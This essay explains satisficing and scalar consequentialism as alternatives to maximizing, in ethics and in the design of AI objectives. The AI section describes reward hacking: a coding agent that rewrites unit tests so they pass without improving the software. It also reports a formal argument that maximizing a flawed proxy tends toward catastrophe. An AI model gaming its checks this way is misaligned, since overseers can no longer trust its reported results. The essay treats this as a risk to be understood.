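# Satisficing and scalar consequentialism as moderate objectives for AI

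## Maximizing consequentialism and two complaints against it

Consequentialism is a family of moral views on which acts are better or worse, or right or wrong, according to how good their consequences are. The best-known is utilitarianism, which Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick developed in the late eighteenth and nineteenth centuries. Classic utilitarians hold that an act is right only if no other act open to the agent would produce a greater balance of pleasure over pain. Later consequentialists have disputed the focus on pleasure, but most have kept the requirement to bring about the best available outcome, which defines maximizing consequentialism.

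Two newer forms of consequentialism do not require maximizing. According to satisficing consequentialism, an act is permissible if its consequences are good enough, even when better ones were available. According to scalar consequentialism, acts are morally better or worse, with no line between right and wrong. AI safety researchers have made similar proposals for systems that pursue a goal without maximizing it. The philosophers and the AI researchers started from different worries about maximizing.

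### A ranking and a rule

Portmore's *Consequentialism* divides a consequentialist view into a ranking of outcomes from best to worst and a rule for judging acts by that ranking. Consequentialists argue about the ranking when they ask whether pleasure alone has value, or whether a parent may rank outcomes differently from a stranger. They argue separately about the rule, which sets how high an act's outcome must rank for the act to be permissible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks classic utilitarianism into eleven claims, including maximizing, and notes that most pairs of them are logically independent. A utilitarian can therefore drop maximizing and keep the rest.

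A donation example shows how much the rule alone can matter. Suppose a donor has $30,000 in savings. *How Much Does It Cost To Save a Life?* (2023), by the charity evaluator GiveWell, estimates that a gift of about $3,000 could save one life in Nigeria by paying for drugs that protect children during the malaria season. That figure is an average. A monthly course costs $1.37 and a child receives 4.4 courses on average, so $3,000 covers roughly 500 children, and about one of them survives who would otherwise have died. Nobody can know which child that will be, or whether the actual number will be zero or two.

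The figure is an expected value: the average of an act's possible values, each weighted by its probability. If an act *a* can lead to several outcomes *s*, each with a value V(*s*), then

EV(*a*) = Σ P(*s* | *a*) × V(*s*)

where P(*s* | *a*) is the probability of outcome *s* if the agent does *a*, and the sum runs over all the outcomes. A 50% chance of saving two lives has the same expected value, counted in lives, as saving one for certain. Some consequentialists assess acts by expected value and others by what actually happens; the example goes by expected value.

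The example also assumes that the harm to the donor of losing all $30,000 would be smaller than the harm of a single death, so the ranking follows the number of lives. The three-life threshold in the satisficing column is arbitrary.

| Option | Expected lives saved | Maximizing | Satisficing (threshold: 3 lives) | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give $30,000 | 10 | Right | Permissible | Best of the four |
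| Give $15,000 | 5 | Wrong | Permissible | Worse than $30,000, better than $3,000 |
| Give $3,000 | 1 | Wrong | Wrong | Worse than $15,000, better than nothing |
| Give nothing | 0 | Wrong | Wrong | Worst of the four |

All three theorists agree on the second column and the order of the rows, and differ only over what to conclude from them. In Portmore's more careful wording, the maximizer's rule is that an act is permissible if and only if no available alternative has a higher-ranked outcome. Two acts that tie for best are therefore both permissible. Some outcomes may also be incomparable, meaning that neither is better and they are not equally good, and the rule does not forbid either act on the basis of that comparison. The donor's four options are neither tied nor incomparable, so the maximizer approves of exactly one.

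### The complaint from ethics

The demandingness objection is that maximizing consequentialism asks the agent to sacrifice too much. A donor who gives $15,000 has given up half their savings and saved about five children, yet for the maximizer this donor has acted wrongly, and so has the neighbour who gave nothing. Even after giving the full $30,000, the donor faces the same question when next month's salary arrives. Peter Singer, whose 1972 essay on famine relief made the argument famous, held that people should go on giving until a further gift would hurt them more than it would help the recipient. The same reasoning applies to time. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Demands and Permissions/Prerogatives*, a person who stays in to watch television acts wrongly if a shift at a food bank would have helped others more. Even the shift is wrong if the same person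 could have helped more still by taking medical aid to Africa.

Portmore offers a case against one reply a maximizer might give, that so much is required of the well-off only because so many others are badly off. Imagine a world in which everyone is already happy, and one person's blood could be used to make a drug that would give each of the other 8,000,000,001 people one extra unit of pleasure, where a unit is the mildest pleasure for the briefest moment. Making the drug would kill the person, at a loss of 8,000,000,000 units. The total would rise by one unit, so a maximizing utilitarian has to conclude that the person must die. This demand is as extreme as any that famine produces, even though no one in this world is poor.

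Maximizing also leaves no room for supererogation, which means doing more good than morality requires. Turri notes in *Satisficing* that it is not wrong to donate five percent of your income to famine relief rather than fifty, but that donating fifty is permissible and obviously better. Most people would say that the donor who gives all $30,000 also does more than morality requires, but for the maximizer that donor has done only the minimum. Norcross (2006) observes in *The Scalar Approach to Utilitarianism* that if every act short of the best is wrong, there appears to be no place for acts that are admirable but not required.

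Some philosophers have looked for room for supererogatory acts in cases where two options tie for best. Portmore lists three conditions for such an act: it is optional, it is praiseworthy, and it goes beyond the call of duty. Suppose Smith can benefit either himself or Jones, with equally good results overall. Benefiting Jones is optional and seems praiseworthy, and a few writers argue that it also goes beyond duty, because Smith does more for others than he had to. Portmore doubts that this is the right sense of "beyond duty", since a person can also exceed a duty to develop their own talents, which may benefit nobody else. Even if the argument works, it applies only to ties, so it does not cover the donor's choice.

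Some maximizers reply that their view is not so demanding in practice. People know their own needs and their family's better than those of distant strangers, so they may do the most good by looking after themselves and their families. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy grants that this reply has some merit but finds it insufficient, because a well-off person cannot seriously doubt that $1,000 does more good for people facing starvation than for his own household.

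The tougher reply is that morality is this demanding and that our discomfort proves little. Chappell's *Deontic Pluralism and the Right Amount of Good* sets out a version due to David Sobel and Liam Murphy. If the donor keeps the $30,000, about ten people die. Why, then, call the maximizing view too demanding on the donor but not the permissive view too demanding on the ten? Defenders of the objection answer that a moral demand falls on whoever has to act. Nobody asks the ten to do anything, so there is no question of whether too much is being asked of them. Chappell accepts that this explains why the complaint counts only the agent's costs, but he thinks it leaves open whether anyone should trust the intuition behind it. Norcross suspects that the intuition serves the interests of the affluent.

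Because of that doubt, Chappell advises critics to focus less on how much maximizing demands and more on where it draws the line between right and wrong. He quotes Peter Railton, who found it odd to place that line "infinitesimally below the very best action possible." In ordinary use, "wrong" applies to conduct bad enough to deserve serious criticism. Extreme poverty may be intolerable and may justify extreme demands, but falling slightly short of the best is not intolerable in itself. Chappell gives the example of someone who gets worked up over a lost penny in Utopia. This version of the complaint is harder to dismiss as self-serving, because it would hold even if the rich owed the poor nearly everything.

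### The complaint from AI

The ethical complaint against maximizing applies even if the ranking of outcomes is correct. Critics who make it agree that saving ten lives is better than saving five. In AI, the trouble starts with errors in the ranking itself.

People who build an AI system cannot write down everything they care about, so they give it a proxy objective, a measurable goal that stands in for what they want. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) formalizes this. The designer's real preferences are a function r\* that assigns a number to each outcome. The agent has only an approximation, r̂, which engineers may have written by hand or fitted to records of which of two results people preferred. The agent learns how its environment works and then adopts the policy, or plan of action, with the highest expected value of r̂. In the terms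 used for moral views, r̂ is the agent's ranking of outcomes, and its rule is to maximize.

Marklund and colleagues call such an objective "consequentialist" because the score depends only on the outcome. They do not use the word to make a moral claim. They contrast consequentialist objectives with ones that score the agent's actions, as when engineers train a system to imitate what people do.

One of their examples is a coding agent that maintains a company's software. Its reward might count the unit tests passed (small automatic checks that each piece of a program works). Better software usually passes more tests, but an agent with permission to edit the tests could rewrite them so that they pass whatever the program does. It would then get a perfect score without improving the software. This is called reward hacking, which means scoring well on a proxy objective in a way its designers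 did not want. It is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart and usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

Maximizing makes a small error in the proxy matter a great deal. Suppose an agent has 1,000 plans available. The proxy correctly scores 999 of them between 0 and 100, but mistakenly gives one harmful plan a score of 150. An agent that chose at random would pick the harmful plan one time in a thousand. A maximizer that considers all the plans picks it every time, even though the proxy is right about 99.9% of them, because that plan has the highest score. A weaker maximizer that could consider only ten plans, drawn at random, would miss the harmful one 99 times in 100, so the risk of choosing it grows as the maximizer gets better at searching.

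Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most of the reward hacking in the earlier literature was benign, and that designers could typically fix it by changing the objective. Their argument concerns much more capable agents. Using a mathematical model, they prove that under stated conditions, maximizing a fixed objective of this kind tends to end in catastrophe, while random or simple behaviour stays safe. How far this result applies in practice depends on how well those conditions fit real systems. Marklund and colleagues also explain why designers still score outcomes. A designer can reward an agent for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it, whereas an agent that only imitates people is of little help with what people cannot do.

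### What Simon meant by satisficing

The word "satisfice" came from economics, and philosophers later used it for a less demanding rule. Herbert Simon set out the idea in 1955, in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, and used the verb, a blend of "satisfy" and "suffice", in a 1956 paper. He was criticizing the "economic man" of textbook theory, who knows all his options, attaches a value and a probability to every outcome, and picks the option with the highest expected value. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could do, these calculations in complicated situations.

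Simon proposed a much simpler procedure. A person selling a house decides that $15,000 is acceptable and takes the first offer that is high enough. Simon called this cut-off an aspiration level. It rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are scarce. He acknowledged that any sensible seller prefers $25,000 to $16,000, but the seller often has to accept or refuse the $16,000 before knowing whether a better offer will come. In an appendix, Simon worked out the cut-off that would maximize the expected sale price, but computing it takes virtually complete information about the probabilities of all the later offers. A seller without that information starts with a high cut-off and adjusts it as offers come in. Looking for a satisfactory option can also greatly reduce the amount of searching. In two chess positions Simon tried, looking ahead eight moves for each player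 meant considering about 10²⁴ legal variations. Searching for a clearly winning line, rather than the best one, cut the number to examine below 100.

Chappell, in *Willpower Satisficing*, describes the economists' version of satisficing as, in effect, a way to maximize expected value once the cost of searching is counted. This slightly oversimplifies Simon's account, in which people generally do not know the cost of further search and so cannot work out when best to stop. Later evidence is mixed in a way that fits his account. Artinger, Gigerenzer and Jacobs (2022), in *Satisficing*, surveyed more than sixty years of research and concluded that satisficing typically does worse than optimizing when the options and probabilities are known, but can do very well when they are not.

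On either reading, Simon was describing how to choose with limited knowledge and time, not setting a moral standard. The seller who accepts $16,000 still thinks $25,000 would have been better, and is not claiming that anyone has a right to stop at enough. The moral use of "satisficing" came in 1984, when the philosopher Michael Slote argued that an act can be right even if the agent could have done better. Simon also had machines in mind, however. Near the end of the 1955 paper, he suggested that surveying different definitions of rationality might help in designing computing equipment.

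Both complaints suggest keeping the ranking but relaxing the rule that requires maximizing, though they concern different problems. The donor would have to give up just as much if the ranking were perfect, while an AI system with a faulty proxy does damage even if it sacrifices nothing by acting on it. A fixed threshold may not even solve the donor's problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a satisficing duty ignores how much an act requires the agent to sacrifice, and Case (2016), in *Rethinking Demandingness*, denies that satisficing or scalar views are any less demanding than maximizing. It is therefore an open question whether one remedy can answer both complaints, and the answer depends on what replaces the maximizing rule.

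## The case for doing enough good

In his 1984 paper, *Satisficing Consequentialism*, Michael Slote supported satisficing with cases of ordinary people who turn down something good for themselves because they are content with what they have. He set these cases out again and defended them against objections in *Moderation, Rationality, and Virtue* (1985), a pair of lectures at Stanford.

### Turning down the better

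Slote adapts Simon's example of a house seller to exclude the usual explanations for a modest asking price. His seller asks for a satisfactory price because that is all he wants. He is not worried that the house will fail to sell, he does not think working out a better price would be too much trouble, and he is not so rich that extra money would mean nothing to him. If a friend pointed out that he would be better off with more, he would agree but leave the price unchanged.

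Even this seller would take the higher of two equally firm bids. Simon likewise held that a company with several options at or above its aspiration level chooses the best of those it knows about. Slote wanted to defend a stronger form of satisficing, in which the agent knowingly rejects a better available option.

His example is an afternoon snack. An office worker who had a good lunch is neither hungry nor full. A refrigerator beside the desk holds free snacks, and the worker knows one would be enjoyable. Many people would leave the refrigerator shut, even if they were not dieting, busy or saving their appetite for dinner. If a colleague offered them a snack, they would say they were fine as they were. Declining the snack does not seem irrational, even though having it would be better and would have no drawback.

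A sceptic can reply that someone who declines the snack gives up nothing, because they do not regard it as a good in the circumstances. Slote thinks this is hard to settle with such a small good, so he gives an example with a larger one. The hero of a fairy tale, granted a single wish, asks for enough money to keep himself and his family comfortable for life. He knows he could be richer, but he confirms his request when the wish-granter asks whether he is sure. Fairy tales often illustrate human folly, but they do not generally present this wish as foolish.

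In his reply to the 1984 paper, Philip Pettit pointed out that the hero might have a hidden motive, such as a fear of offending the wish-granter or a belief that great wealth would corrupt him. He would then still be seeking what is best for himself, but with a broader idea of what that includes. Slote accepts this, but answers that there is no reason to assume such motives are always present.

The wish is also limited as evidence because no sum of money is the largest anyone could ask for, so even a maximizer would have to stop somewhere. The snack case doesn't have this problem, since there are only a few snacks and having one is more enjoyable than having none, but little is lost by declining. Declining a better option would be most surprising when there is a definite best option and the loss is large, and neither case meets both conditions.

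Slote calls the trait these people share moderation. His moderate person is not moderate for the sake of anything else, unlike the Epicureans, who recommended modest desires as a way to a more pleasant life overall. He wants more up to a sensible point and nothing beyond it, whereas an ascetic deliberately leaves himself unsatisfied. A person content with far too little is not moderate, and neither, as Peter Railton remarked to Slote, is someone who will settle only for a very high level of satisfaction. Slote says that reason does not require maximizing, but he does not say that maximizing is irrational.

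These cases concern what people may want for themselves. Slote extended the idea to morality by analogy, arguing that if a person may be content with enough for himself, he may also be content with bringing about enough for others. Thomas Hurka, in *Satisficing and Substantive Values* (2004), gives a moral version of the snack case. A bystander has no duty to fetch you a chocolate bar if you already feel fine, although she would have a duty to make you happier if you were miserable. Most people would probably agree. Still, giving up your own good is different from withholding someone else's. The worker who declines a snack loses only his own enjoyment, but the hero of the fairy tale also settled for less on behalf of his family, who might have chosen differently.

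### One word for three permissions

Philosophers use "satisficing" for at least three claims, and an argument for one of them often does nothing for the others.

The least controversial claim is that settling for enough saves effort. In a later essay, *Two Views of Satisficing* (2004), Slote calls this the instrumental conception. Its supporters think seeking less than the best makes sense only when maximizing is impossible or when settling now leads to the best result overall. He acknowledges that most writers hold this view and that his own is in the minority.

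Saving effort by settling for enough is still different from calculating when to stop, as David Schmidtz explains in *Rationality Within Reason* (1992). A maximizer who takes account of the cost of searching continues as long as

P(better option) × U(better option) − C(further search) > 0

where P is the probability of finding a better option, U is the utility of finding it, and C is the cost of searching further. Suppose a house seller has an offer of $16,000 that will stay open. Another week on the market gives a 10% chance of an offer $5,000 higher, and a week's upkeep costs $600. The expected gain is $500, which is less than $600, so the maximizer sells. A satisficer who wanted at least $15,000 also sells, but does not need to know the 10% or the $600. Neither of them has any reason to leave a free snack in the refrigerator, because in that case there is nothing left to search for.

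Other philosophers use *satisficing* to mean that a person may do less than the best when doing the best would be too great a burden on them. This addresses the demandingness objection. Chappell combines a satisficing account of obligation with a maximizing account of what there is most reason to do. On such a view, the donor with $30,000 in savings could have most reason to give it all and yet be obliged to give only part of it. According to *When Enough Is Not Enough*, Slote's threshold for *enough* is a level of utility, while Chappell's is a level of burden on the agent.

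The boldest claim is that a person may choose or cause an outcome that is merely good enough, even when a better one was available at no extra burden to anyone. Doing so is called gratuitous suboptimality. The snack case seems to support this claim.

Chris Tucker's *How to Think About Satisficing* (2017) distinguishes this permission from one based on sacrifice. To set ignorance aside, Tucker considers only "transparent" situations, in which the agent knows all the options and how they rank. Two people in such a situation might choose the same inferior option for different reasons. Mary wants as much good as she can get, but she takes the lesser option because the better one would violate someone's rights. Tucker calls this motivated submaximization. Suzy wants only enough good, and the lesser option provides it. Tucker reserves the word "satisficing" for people like Suzy.

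A satisficer in Tucker's sense aims to promote some good to a certain degree, less than the most she could achieve, and chooses an inferior option because she knows that it reaches that degree. She must also have this aim purely for its own sake. This excludes someone who adopts a habit of contentment because she has learned that it will bring her the most good in the long run, since her ultimate aim is still to get as much as possible.

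Mary's kind of choice is much easier to defend. Tucker lists three familiar motives for it besides rights. The best option overall may not be the best for one's own family. Two goods may be incommensurable, with no common scale to rank them, so that getting the most of one means accepting less of the other. Or there may be no best option, as when a genie offers you any level of well-being you name. A person's own projects can also be a motive, which would cover a donor who keeps half the savings to pursue them. Each of these motives has many defenders.

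Tucker concludes that almost everyone who claims to defend satisficing has defended only choices like Mary's. Henry Richardson makes a related criticism in *Satisficing: Not Good Enough* (2004). He considers satisficing correct but rather banal if it means only that people cannot optimize because they constantly have to trade off incommensurable values. To say anything more, its defenders have to propose a specific strategy that does not optimize.

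It is hard to say whether Slote defends choices like Suzy's. Tucker said he did in a 2016 article, *Satisficing and Motivated Submaximization (in the Philosophy of Religion)*, but withdrew this a year later. In his 1989 book *Beyond Optimizing*, Slote accepted that a moderate person always has a reason to choose what is best for her, but held that she may decline it because she does not need it. On Tucker's reading, "I don't need it" is a consideration against choosing what is best, so the worker who leaves the snack resembles Mary more than Suzy.

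### Reasons that permit without requiring

Suzy's critics argue that there is always some reason to choose a better option over a worse one, so a person may choose the worse one only when some other consideration counts against the better. Nothing counts against the better option in Suzy's case, so they conclude that she ought to have taken it.

Tucker accepts the first premise but rejects the second, because he thinks that reasons can require a choice and that they can also justify one, which is different. If a reason requires a choice, ignoring it is inappropriate unless there is a strong enough reason on the other side. The pain of an operation is this kind of reason to avoid it, although you may have to accept the pain if only the operation can save your life. A reason that justifies a choice makes it appropriate unless something counts strongly enough against it. The pleasure of a snack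 justifies eating it, unless eating it would leave your hungry child with nothing. Tucker argues that a reason could justify a choice without requiring it, so a person could either act on the reason or ignore it without needing an excuse.

Tucker uses this distinction to state what he takes to be the central principle of satisficing. The fact that one option is better than another always justifies choosing it, but requires choosing it only if the lesser option is not good enough. Suppose Suzy can have 9,000,000 or 9,000,001 units of well-being, and either amount would give her an excellent life. The extra unit is a reason to choose the larger amount, but she does not have to act on it.

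Ben Bradley objects that someone who chooses as Suzy does has no reason to pass up the best option. (He has also devised counterexamples in which an agent goes out of her way to prevent good, which are a harder test for the principle.) Tucker replies that 9,000,000 units of well-being are a very strong reason to choose the option that contains them, and therefore to pass up the alternatives. They would equally justify choosing the larger amount, since it contains them too. He compares this to a utilitarian who can give 50 units of well-being to either Joe or Jack, where the 50 units justify helping either one and passing over the other.

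Some critics call satisficing incoherent because a person who wants as much as possible defeats her own purpose if she knowingly takes less. This objection doesn't apply to Suzy, who wanted enough and got it. Tucker observes that if anyone has this problem, it is Mary, who aims at the most but settles for less, and who needs her countervailing reason to explain why.

These replies show that Suzy's position is consistent, but not that it is correct. In 2017 Tucker thought the debate had reached a stalemate, with no good arguments for or against the position. He later offered an argument for it in *Full Goodness and Divine Satisficing* (2021), while discussing what a perfect God would have reason to do for his creatures. A complete human life that contains one unit of pleasure and no pain seems bad as far as pleasure and pain go, even though it has some of the good thing and none of the bad.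 Tucker's explanation is that human beings ought to have a certain amount of pleasure, and a life with less is deprived. Einstein, by contrast, could have been a little cleverer, but he was not deprived of intelligence. Tucker argues that reasons should follow the same pattern, with a requiring reason to make sure that a life is not deprived and only a justifying reason to improve it further.

The argument gives a reason why the stopping point should matter, which Slote's cases do not. Tucker thinks it works without the medieval theology he starts from, although he also suggests that satisficing may suit God's ethics better than ours. A maximizer could agree that deprivation is worse than a missed improvement and still ask why anyone should be free to pass up an improvement that requires no sacrifice.

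### Enough in itself, or close to the best

Slote's writings leave it unclear what "good enough" is relative to. Hurka (1990), in *Two kinds of satisficing*, separated two meanings. According to absolute-level satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is above a fixed level of goodness. According to comparative satisficing, an outcome is good enough if it is reasonably close to the best one the agent could bring about. Hurka's later essay explains when they agree and when they diverge:

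| Situation | Absolute-level satisficing | Comparative satisficing |
|---|---|---|
| Things are far below the level and will stay below it whatever the agent does | The agent must do everything possible | The agent must make a reasonable share of the largest possible improvement |
| Things are far below the level, and the agent can bring them somewhat above it | The agent must bring them up to the level | Roughly the same |
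| Things are already above the level | The agent need do nothing | The agent must still make a reasonable share of the largest possible improvement |

Hurka rejects comparative satisficing because it lets you leave some pain unrelieved even when you could relieve all of it without any sacrifice. If a reasonable share of the best result is enough, you may relieve most of one person's intense pain and leave the rest, or help some of the many people in pain and ignore the others. Absolute-level satisficing requires you to keep helping until people are reasonably well off. After that it requires nothing more, which is the result Hurka wants in the chocolate bar case.

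Hurka approves of satisficing only for subjective values, such as pleasure, happiness and the satisfaction of desires. Goods such as knowledge and achievement may be valuable regardless of how much a person wants or enjoys them, and for these he thinks maximizing is more plausible. Someone with the talent of Bach or Einstein could reach any ordinary threshold of achievement with little effort, and Hurka finds it hard to believe that this person's duty to develop his talents would end there. Everyday language seems to him to support the distinction. People tell each other to be happy, not to be as happy as they can be, but the Olympic motto is about being faster, higher and stronger, not just reasonably so.

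Hurka presents this as a balance of intuitions, not a proof. He notes that all of Slote's examples concern subjective values such as pleasure, so they give little support to satisficing about knowledge or achievement. A consequentialist who values these as well as happiness might have to satisfice about happiness and maximize the rest.

### Lower demands, generosity and outcomes

Satisficing consequentialists hope to ask less of people than maximizers do, and to leave room for supererogation, while still caring about outcomes. If the threshold is three expected lives, the donor may stop at $15,000, and giving the full $30,000 goes beyond what morality requires. Turri thinks common sense is already committed to satisficing, because it treats larger gifts as better but optional. He is more cautious about claiming that satisficing is less demanding. Without the maximizing rule, a gift of $100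 might be good enough, but this is not guaranteed.

Hurka's distinction helps explain why, because his absolute level applies to how well off people are, whereas the three-life threshold applied to what the gift achieved. Children at risk of dying from malaria are far below any acceptable level, and one donor cannot bring them all above it. Absolute-level satisficing therefore requires the donor to do everything possible, as maximizing does. Comparative satisficing would allow the donor to stop earlier, but it would also allow someone to leave another person in pain even when relieving it would require no sacrifice.

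A theorist who wants to let the donor stop giving, but not to excuse the person who leaves pain unrelieved, has to consider what each would give up by helping. The donor would give up savings, while the other person would give up nothing. But the ranking of outcomes already counts the donor's loss equally with everyone else's, and giving still ranks higher. The theorist must therefore give that loss extra weight when deciding what the donor may do.

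Suzy's kind of satisficing needs no such addition. As Tucker points out, its defenders can hold that whether a choice is appropriate depends entirely on how good the options are. They deny only that every available improvement is required. Below the threshold, other things being equal, they require as much as a maximizer does. Above it, doing more is still better and there is a reason to do it, which leaves room for supererogation. This is the more purely consequentialist way to relax the maximizing rule, but it also permits people to pass up improvements that require no sacrifice. A permission based on the agent's sacrifice avoids that result by counting the sacrifice twice.

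## The case for ranking acts as better or worse, without right and wrong

Maximizers and satisficers both rank acts from better to worse and call any act below some threshold wrong. Scalar consequentialists also rank acts, but they don't set a threshold for wrongness.

Slote discussed "scalar morality" in 1985, but the view's main defender is Alastair Norcross, who began arguing for it as a graduate student in 1988, according to *Alastair Norcross, Morality by Degrees* (Nojoumian, 2024). In *A consequentialist case for rejecting the right*, Howard-Snyder and Norcross (1993) objected that maximizers and satisficers both treat rightness as all-or-nothing, which goes against the spirit of consequentialism. Norcross (2020) defended the scalar view at book length in *Morality by degrees*. His arguments are meant only for people who already find consequentialism attractive.

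### Reasons to do one thing rather than another

Norcross holds that a moral reason is always a reason to do one thing rather than another. The better act A would be than act B, the stronger the agent's reason to do A rather than B. In the donation example, giving $30,000 instead of $15,000 saves five more lives on average, while giving $3,000 instead of nothing saves one more. If the strength of a reason is proportional to the difference in goodness, the donor's reason to prefer $30,000 to $15,000 is five times as strong as the reason to prefer $3,000 to nothing.

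Norcross thinks that once we know how good each option is compared with the others, there are no more moral facts about them to discover. He gives the example of a doctor who hears of an epidemic in a remote village and could go to help, at great risk to himself. Going would be the best thing he could do, but Norcross says neither that the doctor has to go nor that he would be morally spotless if he stayed at home.

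McElwee (2022) points out in *Right and Wrong* that other consequentialists can accept much of this. Satisficers need a ranking before they can put a threshold on it, and they can agree that there is much more reason to do a much better act. Only scalar consequentialists claim that there are no obligations, permissions or prohibitions at the fundamental level of morality. Norcross therefore has to show that a line between right and wrong adds nothing to the ranking, not just that the ranking is useful.

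### Goodness comes in degrees

Norcross's simplest argument contrasts consequentialism with deontology, which judges acts by features such as whether they break a promise or kill an innocent person. An act either has such a feature or it doesn't, so it makes sense for deontologists to treat wrongness as all-or-nothing. Consequentialists judge an act by how much good it does compared with the alternatives, which is a matter of degree, and Norcross asks why they should treat rightness any differently. He suspects they adopted the deontologists' assumption that the central task of a moral theory is to say what our duties are.

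This argument is weak on its own. Lawlor (2009) objects that all-or-nothing properties often depend on properties that come in degrees. For example, jumps vary in length, but an athlete either wins the long jump or does not. A consequentialist could likewise define rightness by a cut-off. But Norcross can still ask why someone who cares about the amount of good should care especially about reaching one particular amount.

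### Any cut-off is arbitrary

A satisficer who says that people must give 10 percent of their income has to explain why the figure is not 9 or 11. Norcross thinks maximizers face the same problem, even though the best option may seem a natural place to draw the line. He considers the line between the best act and the second best an arbitrary convention, like the lines people draw in races. People care more about the difference between first and second place than about the difference between seventh and eighth, even when the gap between the two leaders is much smaller. But they also give medals to the top three, and they could just as easily honour all three equally.

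A maximizer can reply that a ranking determines its own top, whereas somebody has to pick the 10 percent. That makes the maximizer's line definite, but not necessarily important. Norcross illustrates the difference with a line he accepts as natural, between good and bad states of affairs. A utilitarian can count each being's experience as positive if it is better than no experience and negative if it is worse, then call a world good if the total is above zero.

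Norcross imagines two gods, Bart and Lisa, who are each about to flip a coin to decide which of two worlds to create. Bart's options have values of −1 and +1, and Lisa's have values of +1 and +1 billion. You have time to persuade only one of them to choose the better world. Persuading Bart would ensure a good world instead of a bad one, while Lisa's world will be good either way. Persuading Lisa is still clearly more important, because her options differ by almost a billion and Bart's by only 2.

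If even the line between good and bad has no importance of its own, a line drawn at 10 percent needs special defence. Satisficers have tried to give one based on how much the agent sacrifices or when people deserve blame.

### Giving 9, 10 or 11 percent

Norcross also argues that crossing the line from wrong to right matters no more than an equal improvement anywhere else. Suppose that morality requires people to give at least 10 percent of their income, and that Smith and Jones each earn $300,000. Smith is deciding between giving 9 and 10 percent, and Jones between 10 and 11. For each of them, the extra 1 percent is $3,000, which saves about one life by GiveWell's estimate.

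| Person | Smaller gift | Larger gift | Extra lives saved | Crosses the line? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smith | $27,000 (9%), wrong | $30,000 (10%), permissible | 1 | Yes |
| Jones | $30,000 (10%), permissible | $33,000 (11%), permissible | 1 | No |

You can try to persuade Smith and Jones to give more, and you would be equally persuasive with each. If it mattered in itself that people act rightly, you should spend more of your time on Smith. Norcross, whose own figures are slightly different, says a utilitarian would tell you to spend equal time on both. The utilitarian wants to get money to people who need it, and $3,000 from Jones helps them as much as $3,000 from Smith.

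In a second version, the sums at stake differ slightly. The line is now at $10,000 for both men. Smith is wavering between $9,000 and $10,000, and Jones between $7,999 and $9,000, so Jones will fall short whatever he decides. Suppose that getting someone across the line is worth as much as an extra *w* dollars in donations. Then

value of persuading Smith = 1,000 + *w*

value of persuading Jones = 1,001

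If *w* were more than 1, persuading Smith would be more important, even though it raises less money. Norcross says no utilitarian would think so, which means *w* is at most 1. The same argument applies if Jones's extra dollar is reduced to a cent, or to any smaller amount, so crossing the line cannot add any value beyond the money.

Gerald Lang objects that this kind of argument would also defeat the scalar view. Tobia, in *A Defense of Scalar Utilitarianism*, sets out Lang's example, in which an adviser can either get Jones to give 20 percent and Smith nothing, or get each of them to give 10 percent. The total is the same, so a utilitarian adviser is indifferent. He does not care how many of the gifts are right, but he also does not seem to care that 20 percent from Jones is better than 10 percent from Jones. If whatever the adviser ignores is morally unimportant, then better and worse are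 as unimportant as right and wrong.

Tobia replies that a fact can be fundamental to a theory without being relevant to every decision. It would be better for everyone in Washington to give 20 percent than 10, but this does not help an adviser choosing between Smith and Jones. In Lang's example, Jones gives more only if Smith gives less, so the adviser may care how good each gift is and still be indifferent. In Norcross's example, nothing offsets the fact that persuading Smith would turn a wrong act into a right one, so a utilitarian who thought rightness fundamental would favour Smith.

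This answers Lang, but someone who believes in a line between right and wrong can also say that a fact may matter without being relevant to every decision. Smith may act wrongly by giving 9 percent, even if that has no bearing on how a third person should spend the afternoon. Norcross has a good case that wrongness adds nothing to the value of outcomes, but the line might still have some other purpose.

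The most obvious purpose for a line between right and wrong would be to mark which acts deserve blame. Mill wrote that we call something wrong only if we think a person ought to be punished for it, even if only by their own conscience. Howard-Snyder and Norcross deny that consequentialists can explain wrongness this way, because a utilitarian judges blaming someone, like any other act, by the good it does. Norcross imagines a woman called Agnes who has always done as much good as she could. Punishing her as a scapegoat might do more good than leaving her alone, but it would be absurd to conclude that she had done something wrong. McElwee replies that whether it is useful to punish Agnes is a separate question from whether she deserves blame. That distinction would give the line a purpose, but only for consequentialists who accept that whether someone deserves blame does not depend on the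 results of blaming them.

### What people mean by "right"

Scalar consequentialists need to explain why people talk so much about right and wrong if neither is part of fundamental morality. Norcross suggests that this is partly because of the examples people usually consider. When the choice is between helping an old lady across the road and mugging her, helping is so much better that nobody hesitates to call it right and mugging wrong. People then assume that one option must also be wrong when the two are much closer in value, such as helping the old lady and giving blood.

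People also tend to think of morality as a set of commands, which are easier to follow than reasons of varying strength. Norcross accepts that a society may be happier if it believes in a line between right and wrong, but he thinks only extensive empirical research could settle this. If such a line is useful, consequentialists can compare the results of drawing it in different places, and the best place may vary between societies.

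In the 2020 book, Norcross adds a contextualist account of what "right" means. An act is right if and only if it is at least as good as the appropriate alternative, and the conversation determines which alternative that is. Suppose the donor gives $15,000. Among friends who give very little, the appropriate alternative might be a gift of $100, so "the donor did the right thing" would be true. Among strict maximizers, it might be the full $30,000, and the same sentence would be false. The two groups could still agree completely about how much good the gift did.

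Norcross expects the standard in most ordinary conversations to reflect difficulty, risk and self-sacrifice. In one of his examples, a rescuer could save up to ten people from a burning building, but only at very great risk. Saving all ten becomes the standard only when he imagines a conversation among committed maximizers or people who take Christ as their moral ideal.

Nojoumian treats "harm" in a similar way. He describes an angry attacker who holds back and hurts his victim only slightly. Without this attack, the attacker would have made a more violent one, so the victim is better off than he would otherwise have been. It would be odd to conclude that the attacker did not harm the victim. In most conversations, the appropriate comparison is not with a worse attack, so it is true to say that the attacker harmed the victim.

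With contextualism, Norcross can agree that many everyday judgements about right and wrong are true without adding anything to the ranking. But the account depends heavily on the word "appropriate", and McElwee doubts that the topic of a conversation can affect what someone is morally permitted to do.

### Rightness in degrees

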